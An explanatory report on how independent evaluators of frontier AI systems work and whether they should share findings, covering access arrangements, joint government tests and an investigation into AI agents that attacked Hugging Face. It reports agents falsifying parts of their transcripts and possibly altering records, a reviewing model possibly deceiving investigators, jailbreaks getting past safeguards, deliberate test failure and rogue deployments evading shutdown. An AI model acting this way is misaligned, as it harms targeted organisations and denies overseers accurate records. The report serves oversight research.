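# Should independent evaluators of the same AI system share their findings?

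## Who examines a frontier AI system from outside, and what does each examiner see?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers test them before release to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as intended. Outside evaluators, which are organisations that the developer neither owns nor runs, also test these systems or review the developer's safety claims.

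By late 2026, several outside evaluators often examined the same system. Each usually had its own contract with the developer and saw its own portion of the developer's internal material. They got most of their information about the developer from the developer itself. Whether they should share their findings is unsettled. Sharing might expose an error or omission that no evaluator could see alone. It might also pass one evaluator's mistake on to the others, spread confidential information, or make it unclear who is responsible for a wrong conclusion.

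Outside evaluation of frontier AI systems is new and mostly voluntary. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems surprised their developers, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

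### The evaluators and their work

Governments run some evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute) has been building its testing team since November 2023, and its US counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A state body can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, according to the UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

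Independent research organisations, several of them non-profits, do much of the remaining work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long a task AI agents can complete and assesses developers' risk management. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers, and Transluce's work includes studying the quality of evaluations themselves. Commercial firms also take part, including the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty, and the start-up Goodfire, which sells tools for analysing what goes on inside a model.

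Examiners of every kind may test the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model. Different kinds of examiner can also work together. Scale AI, a commercial firm, announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it had agreed to develop tests with the American institute. Scale would run the tests, and the model's developer would choose whether government institutes saw the results.

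Outside evaluators run several kinds of tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do. For these, UK AISI uses question sets graded by another AI model, long computer tasks that the model must complete by itself, open-ended probing by specialists, and studies that compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. The quickest take a few days and the most thorough several weeks. Safeguard tests measure how easily someone could get past the protections around the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Capability tests show little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer, so in cybersecurity and biology OpenAI gives testers versions with and without the protections. A growing number of tests examine propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as whether it deceives.

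An evaluator can also review the developer's own evidence without testing the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside reviewers over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such reviews "confirmation" and reserves "robustness" for work in which outsiders apply their own methods. It concedes that a review of methods cannot catch faults that appear only when someone runs the tests.

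An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. It covers the company as well as the model, including how the company protects its systems from theft and who decides that a release is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that full audits did not yet exist at the end of 2025. However, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels.

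In embedded evaluation, the newest form, an outside evaluator's staff work inside the developer's premises or systems. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment staff have. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors on narrower terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that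 none could read the company's internal messages.

### How information reaches each evaluator

The developer normally deals with each evaluator separately. They agree on a scope and sign a contract with a confidentiality clause, and the developer gives the evaluator access to some of its models or documents. The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which summarises them in its own publication, usually the "system card" that accompanies a new model. The evaluator may also publish a longer account, often after the developer has reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues found that the developers' summaries were thin and inconsistent, often omitted methods, and left some evaluators unnamed. An evaluator may therefore first learn of another's findings through the developer's summary in the system card.

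Evaluators of the same model can see different things. According to Brundage and colleagues, most get no more access than an ordinary user, while a select few get early or privileged access. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is failing a test on purpose. A tester who sees only final answers could mistake deliberate failure for inability. Testing time also varies. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, though OpenAI had agreed to five, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

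Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator on the highest tier when Anthropic announced the scheme.

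OpenAI instead divided the work by subject, as it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms from the company's statement and those of the assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI opens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
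| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test episodes, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety case documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

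One of the claims Apollo will assess is that strong evaluations do not draw out subversive behaviour, and part of the evidence for it is OpenAI's evaluation results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. If Transluce found a gap and Apollo heard of it in time, it could weaken one of Apollo's conclusions.

An evaluator can also hold confidential information from several competing developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied several companies' internal models, wrote a private report for each company, let each approve which non-public details could be published, and then published one report covering them all.

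### Two kinds of independence

People who call an evaluator independent usually mean that the developer does not fund it, select it, edit its findings or choose the evidence it sees. An evaluator may be independent in some of these ways but not others.

Money is the most familiar concern. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists not only fees but also shares in the developer and the prospect of a later job there. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day the two companies announced their partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with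 frontier developers. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which seems to conflict with that condition. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But it has disclosed that free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and critics point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

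The other three freedoms concern control over team selection, editing and the choice of evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

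Independence between evaluators is a different property: the degree to which one evaluator's errors and judgments are unrelated to another's. Two evaluators can lose it without communicating if they use the same test questions or rely on the same document from the developer. Shared software can also reduce it. UK AISI built its testing framework, Inspect, for the whole field to use, so a fault in it could affect many results at once.

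An evaluator can be independent of the developer without being independent of other evaluators, and vice versa. A non-profit may take no money from a developer, choose its own evidence and publish without approval, but still borrow its test questions from another evaluator. If those questions are faulty, both will probably reach the same wrong answer. A consultancy that depends on the developer's fees and submits its drafts for approval can still be independent of the non-profit if it writes its own questions and has never seen the non-profit's work.

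### What evaluators could share, and how

"Sharing findings" can mean several things. A finding, in the full sense, is a result together with the data, method and assumptions behind it, and an evaluator could hand over some of these and keep the rest. Take an imaginary test of whether a model gives useful help with laboratory work on viruses. The evaluator could share:

- the raw data, here the full transcripts of the model's answers;
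- the test items, meaning the questions and the marking scheme;
- the methods, such as how it worded the prompts, which tools it gave the model and how many attempts it allowed;
- the results, say 70 correct answers out of 100;
- the conclusion, perhaps that the model would help a beginner in a way that matters;
- what the developer told it, for instance that the tested version was the one the public would get.

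The last item is the only one the evaluator did not produce, and it is easy to overlook because it seems like background. If the developer told two evaluators different things, neither would notice until they compared what they had heard.

The ways of sharing run from no contact at all to a single team. Six arrangements cover most of the range:

- Under full separation, no evaluator uses another's findings at any stage. Readers put the results together for themselves.
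- In an exchange through the developer, each evaluator reports to the company, and the company decides what to pass on to the others.
- In an exchange by publication, evaluators learn of one another's work only from what each has made public, as any reader could.
- Staged sharing has two steps. The evaluators first record their findings separately, and only afterwards exchange them.
- A joint team brings staff of several organisations together to examine the same evidence and report as one group. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit worked in this way at OpenAI in 2026, after the company's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
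- With reports to a central body, each evaluator sends its findings to an organisation that compares them and decides what to tell the evaluators, the developer and the public.

Evaluators can combine these arrangements, using different ones for different kinds of material. For example, two evaluators might never show each other their test items, but exchange results in stages and tell a central body what the developer told each of them.

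## How have outside evaluators worked together so far?

Most documented cooperation between outside evaluators has been between government institutes. Fewer cases involve non-profits, and most of those date from 2026. People call many of these projects "joint", whether two teams published side by side or two researchers probed one system together.

### Two governments, one model

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on the safety feedback it gave the companies. The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December.

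In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI, as they were then called, described their tests as "separate but complementary". Each had a limited period with the model, used its own test sets and reported its own scores. The introductions to their technical reports on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) state in one sentence that the institutes ran independent tests and worked together on methods and interpretation. That sentence does not make clear whether either team saw the other's scores before settling its own. Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release and published results afterwards. UK AISI left its biology findings on Sonnet out of the public account, which includes only US AISI's.

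The cybersecurity results show what a second test set can add. The American team used 40 public hacking challenges, and the British team used 47, 32 of them privately developed. The table compares the share of challenges each model solved with the share solved by the best of the other models the institutes tested.

| Model | US challenges | UK challenges, "cybersecurity apprentice" level |
|---|---|---|
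| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| OpenAI o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 46% (best comparison model: 46%) |

Someone who read only the American figures would have thought o1 a clear step up from earlier models, but the British figures showed no advance. On an easier set of British challenges, o1 scored 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. The results do not contradict each other, because the questions differed. They are also imprecise, since Sonnet's shortfall in the American test amounts to one challenge out of 40. The benefit of the joint test was therefore broader coverage, and nothing in these figures shows that one institute corrected an error by the other.

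Both teams found that they could get past the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and the British team added some of its own. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it would have been if they had used identical attacks.

In 2025 the two institutes moved on to longer projects on safeguards. OpenAI divided the work by subject, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). From May, UK AISI tested protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly weekly. The US institute, by then the Center for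 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT Agent and in July worked on the security of the released product.

Under separate agreements, both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. They could see the classifiers' scores and the company's records of known vulnerabilities. Comparing their findings could have shown how many problems both institutes found and how many only one did. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits its examples to government testers in general, without saying which institute found what.

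It is even less clear what the institutes shared with each other. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI completed the work in partnership with UK AISI. UK AISI also praised the collaboration in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Both announcements referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details, so the developers wrote the fullest public accounts of the tests of their own systems.

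By July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had gone as far as merging their results. They tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published a joint report one week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Every result is presented as joint. This gives readers a single set of conclusions, which is easier to use than two, but they cannot see who ran which test or whether the teams ever disagreed.

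### When one institute loses access

A joint test requires both institutes to have access to the model, and in September 2026 they no longer both had access to some of the newest American models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first, although similar American bodies had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

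Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Trump administration had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. METR, an American non-profit, did examine Opus 5.5 before its release, according to its list of publications, *Updates*. An evaluator's access could therefore depend on where it is based, as well as on its skill or its relations with the developer.

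The administration soon reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test leading models before release. But when a reporter asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change was more pessimistic, calling any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

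### The same test in different hands

The clearest evidence that an exchange can correct an error comes from a much easier test. Ten governments and institutions, including the US, the UK, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, belong to a network of institutes that began work in November 2024. For its first exercise, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore each gave Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, the same school mathematics problems. They also gave it a reading test in which some questions had no answer. The scores, in per cent, come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

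| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as first run | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading, with each team's own prompts | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The British and American teams put the uncertainty in their mathematics scores at about half a percentage point, so chance could hardly explain a gap of 6.5 points. The three teams exchanged their code and the model's full output, went through the transcripts together, and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while working out a problem. Singapore then corrected its score. Working alone, it might well have published 89.9 with no reason to doubt it. Comparing scores alone would have shown that something was wrong, but the teams needed the code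 and transcripts to find the causes.

The reading test had no such fault. The American team told its model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. This difference seems to explain much of the gap of more than nine points. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a gap that large could put the same model above a threshold in one team's results and below it in another's, and readers would need to know each team's methods to understand why.

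The network concluded that teams should settle their methods earlier, for example by registering their plans before they start. In its second exercise, in February 2025, it agreed on a common approach to prompting for the cybersecurity tests and used UK AISI's Inspect software throughout. This saved time, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It also removed a way of catching errors, which the network did not discuss. The Singapore error came to light because three teams had set up the same test differently. In the second exercise, the British team ran all the cybersecurity tests and the other members studied the records, so there was no second run to compare with theirs.

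Members worked more independently in the language tests of the same exercise. Singapore put questions to two models in ten languages, and another AI model graded the answers. Members then separately graded the answers in their own languages. The automatic grades had looked roughly comparable across languages, but members found them less reliable in several, particularly those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Australia and Japan also reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

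Nine members took part in the third and largest exercise, which tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore again ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and institutes elsewhere judged whether the agents had behaved safely. This time, as participants in the previous round had asked, the organisers kept the AI graders' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet so that the verdicts would not influence them. Depending on the language, the human graders disagreed with one AI grader in 15% to 36% of cases and with the other in 23% to 41%. Some of this disagreement might not have appeared if they had seen the verdicts first.

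The human graders also sometimes disagreed about whether the same record of an agent's actions showed harm. For example, they differed over whether an agent could acceptably send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Better software could not have resolved this disagreement. The institutes discussed unclear cases as they went, but concluded that they should have agreed earlier on what would count as a pass.

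For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the European Union's AI Office and Australia first ran identical tests to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings, and other institutes helped read the transcripts. The readers found that one task in a public test set told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt, when the file's real name was encrypt.py. This error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Without a close reading of the transcripts, any number of teams could have run that task and agreed on a figure that was too low.

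Sharing summaries can introduce errors. Seah and colleagues report that a model they call Model E did worse as they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models, so an evaluator who read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

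These exercises avoided the hardest problem in sharing findings about frontier systems, which is protecting confidential information. The first two used models that anyone can download, and most of the material was public tests, so the teams had few secrets to protect. Since then, the network has turned to common standards. When UK AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had not yet agreed on what information evaluators should share. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they completed their first guide for outside evaluators in July 2026, and it covers how to make results comparable.

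### Non-profits and the developers' secrets

Non-profits have worked with far more confidential material, but usually one evaluator at a time. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR also drew on published system cards and an exercise in which one of its staff had tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

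An evaluator with evidence from four companies, as METR had, can notice a problem they all share or a precaution only one has taken. It doesn't need to exchange findings with other evaluators to do this, because it already holds all the evidence. But nobody outside METR can check how it interpreted that evidence, and METR accepted limits on what it would say. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The companies could not veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication and could redact their own confidential details. METR mentioned those redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

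Partly to stay on good terms with the companies, METR also let any of them leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. As a result, readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR has also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with the pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025. It reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one on the automation of research. A second reviewer of the same section could have shown whether METR had missed a weak argument, but METR names no other reviewer of these sections in its list of publications and mentions no exchange of comments. On that evidence, the reviews show one outside organisation checking a developer and reveal little about how evaluators might check each other.

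Two non-profits worked side by side at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring of its agents. CNA reported that they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal what it had redacted. They found problems that OpenAI says it has since fixed, but they had not verified the fixes.

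The two researchers cooperated more closely than evaluators did in any of the government tests of unreleased models, since they worked on the same system at the same time. This also makes their individual contributions hard to separate. OpenAI received one report from the pair, so it is unknown how many problems both would have found independently.

Evaluators also have ongoing relationships outside particular projects. METR says it is a partner of UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Through such relationships, evaluators can share methods even when their contracts forbid them to discuss a developer.

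In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's publicly available models. Both relaxed some external safeguards to allow the testing, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. A rival developer has expertise and computing power that few non-profits can match, and it does not need the other company's fees. But it gains customers if the other's product looks unsafe. Few companies would show a competitor the internal material that METR saw, so the arrangement suits tests of finished models better than audits of how a company works.

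### Which arrangements have evaluators tried?

The cases fit the six arrangements unevenly:

| Arrangement | Nearest case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full separation | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Poorly: METR's list names no second evaluator of the same sections |
| Exchange through the developer | The 2025 work on Anthropic's safeguards | Uncertain: Anthropic gave testers its records of known vulnerabilities, but did not say whether these included the other institute's discoveries |
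| Exchange by publication | The Frontier Risk Report | Well in part: METR used published system cards alongside confidential evidence |
| Staged sharing | The network's first exercise | Fairly well: teams ran the tests separately and then exchanged code and output, but they also met every week |
| Joint team | The pilot at OpenAI, and the investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Well |
| Reports to a central body | The network's third exercise | Loosely: Singapore gathered the grades and led the analysis, but it also ran the tests |

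The American and British institutes' joint testing has fit different categories at different times. In 2024 the institutes tested separately and discussed methods and interpretation, which resembles staged sharing without a clear first stage. By the Kimi K3 report, they were publishing as a joint team. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models fit none of the six categories, because each company examined different models.

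None of these cases involved a central body that received confidential findings from several evaluators and compared them. No group of evaluators recorded separate conclusions about an unreleased frontier model, exchanged them, and then published what had changed. The closest example of that procedure concerned school mathematics. No evaluators published a comparison of what a developer had told each of them.

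## What happens when each evaluator relies only on what the developer supplies?

Agreement between evaluators means less if they all worked from the same material. A developer might leave a serious fault out of the documents it gives evaluators, deliberately or because it has not noticed the fault. Every evaluator could then work carefully and still reach the same wrong answer.

### One omission, many evaluators

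A simple formula shows how far a shared source limits the value of extra evaluators. Let c be the probability that the developer's material omits an important fact from everyone's copy. If the material does include the fact, each of n evaluators overlooks it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that they all miss it is:

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers the cases in which nobody could have found the fact, and the second covers those in which everybody could have but nobody did. Extra evaluators shrink only the second term. Suppose that c is 0.1 and p is 0.2:

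| Evaluators | Chance that all miss the fact | Share of those misses due to the developer's omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.136 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.100 | more than 99% |

The second evaluator halves the risk, and the third removes about a fifth of what is left. More evaluators would add almost nothing, because no number of them can bring the risk below 0.1. Better material would reduce the risk more than adding evaluators. If c fell to 0.05, two evaluators would both miss the fact with probability 0.088, which is lower than any number could achieve with the original material. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because evaluators may also overlook the same things for other reasons, such as similar training.

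Sharing findings can help uncover a missing fact only if the developer gave it to at least one evaluator. Suppose only one of two evaluators receives a document that reveals the fact. If they work separately, the chance that nobody notices the fact is 0.2, since only one of them can read the document. If that evaluator shares the document and the other reads it independently, the chance falls to 0.04. But if neither received the document, they won't learn the fact even if they share everything they have.

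Sharing findings can also reveal inconsistent answers. A developer might tell one evaluator that it ran a safeguard test once, and tell another that it ran the test four times and reported the best result. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that at least one is false. The evaluators would still need the test records to find out which answer is true. Matching answers would show only that the developer is consistent, so they wouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

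A developer that expects evaluators to share findings may also change what it tells them. An honest developer will take more care to give them all the same full account, but one that wants to hide a fact will have to hide it from all of them, and they cannot detect that kind of omission by sharing findings.

### Can a sceptical reader force the facts out?

An omission need not mislead anyone who draws the right conclusion from it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their simplest case, a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer does not. The seller can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any statement. A naive buyer takes the seller's selection of facts at face value and may pay too much. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst that the disclosed facts allow, so the seller has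 a reason to disclose everything.

To see why, suppose developers test their models for a dangerous ability and get scores spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 100. Each may publish its score or stay silent. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer with a lower score will publish. The silent ones now average 75, so those with scores below 75 will publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst scores stay silent, and readers can infer that a silent developer's score is close to 100.

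Full disclosure of this kind depends on conditions that frontier AI evaluation often fails to meet. One is that readers know the developer has the relevant fact, but the developer may not have it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company found evidence of its own responsibility only on 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An evaluator who had asked OpenAI about security incidents on 15 July could have received an honest answer that omitted the attack.

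Even a little doubt about what developers know makes silence safer for those with bad scores. Suppose one developer in ten has never run the imaginary test, and readers cannot tell which ones. Readers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst, since some silent developers have ordinary models. They will instead assume a score of about 76, so every developer with a worse score does better by staying silent.

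Evaluators must also be able to check what the developer tells them and notice what is missing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the information evaluators receive about models is limited and often unverifiable. An evaluator that does not know a test took place can hardly draw conclusions from the missing result.

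Finally, the developer must lose something by staying silent. A buyer can refuse to buy, but most outside evaluators cannot stop a release, and they may lose access if they press too hard. Developers also have acceptable reasons to withhold material, such as protecting trade secrets, so a company hiding something embarrassing can give the same explanation.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that when several informants have sufficiently opposed interests, even an unsophisticated listener can learn the truth, because one of them will always gain by revealing it. Two evaluators of the same developer both depend on one informant, the developer, so they don't count as competing informants. Hugging Face, by contrast, was a second informant. It had its own records and its own reasons to publish them, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

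### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of that attack shows how evaluators can test a developer's material for gaps. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their method in detail. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

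OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the period the researchers would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers were not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were adequate.

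The plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The researchers ended up spending six there, over three visits, as they asked for more of the agents' transcripts, the records of what each agent had done and thought:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers concluded about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | They knew too little about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts to draw confident conclusions |
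| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The set held a minority of the relevant activity, later put at roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held a little over 90% of the relevant activity |

The researchers discovered the gap by checking the transcripts against the messages that the agents had sent one another, which OpenAI had also given them. During the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. After the third visit, the researchers could find the exact point where an agent had written a message in 93 of 100 cases, and the likely author in nearly all the others.

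If OpenAI had given a second team the same 285 transcripts, both teams would have missed the same material, and their agreement would have looked reassuring. Two teams with different selections could have noticed the gap by comparing what they had received. Here one team found it alone because it had a second record and enough time to use it.

The check had limits, since both records came from OpenAI. If a message was missing from the copy, no one could use it to find a missing transcript. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after the agents had gained enough control over the system to alter its contents. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so but could not rule it out. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A developer can therefore mislead evaluators even when it hands over its records in good faith.

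The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers could not rule out that it had deceived them. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn, reportedly even from its own researchers. A second team using GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have ended up with some of the same distortions in its analysis, even with different transcripts.

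Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, so the researchers paraphrased others. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement helps sceptical readers, who would otherwise have to guess whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an unwelcome finding, but they still have to trust the researchers' judgment of what was important.

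OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The report drew partly on the researchers' work, but they had not seen it in advance or agreed to check it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The researchers had asked about the agents' instructions and summarised them, so their report partly filled that gap.

Critics thought the investigation was too small and narrow to count as independent. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed only to certain questions and had power over the published text, and that the researchers depended on its goodwill for access to future incidents. Some argued that the team should have withdrawn or protested when it could not examine how the agents' cooperation had begun.

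The researchers conceded part of this, writing that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced what they wrote and redacted. They still stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

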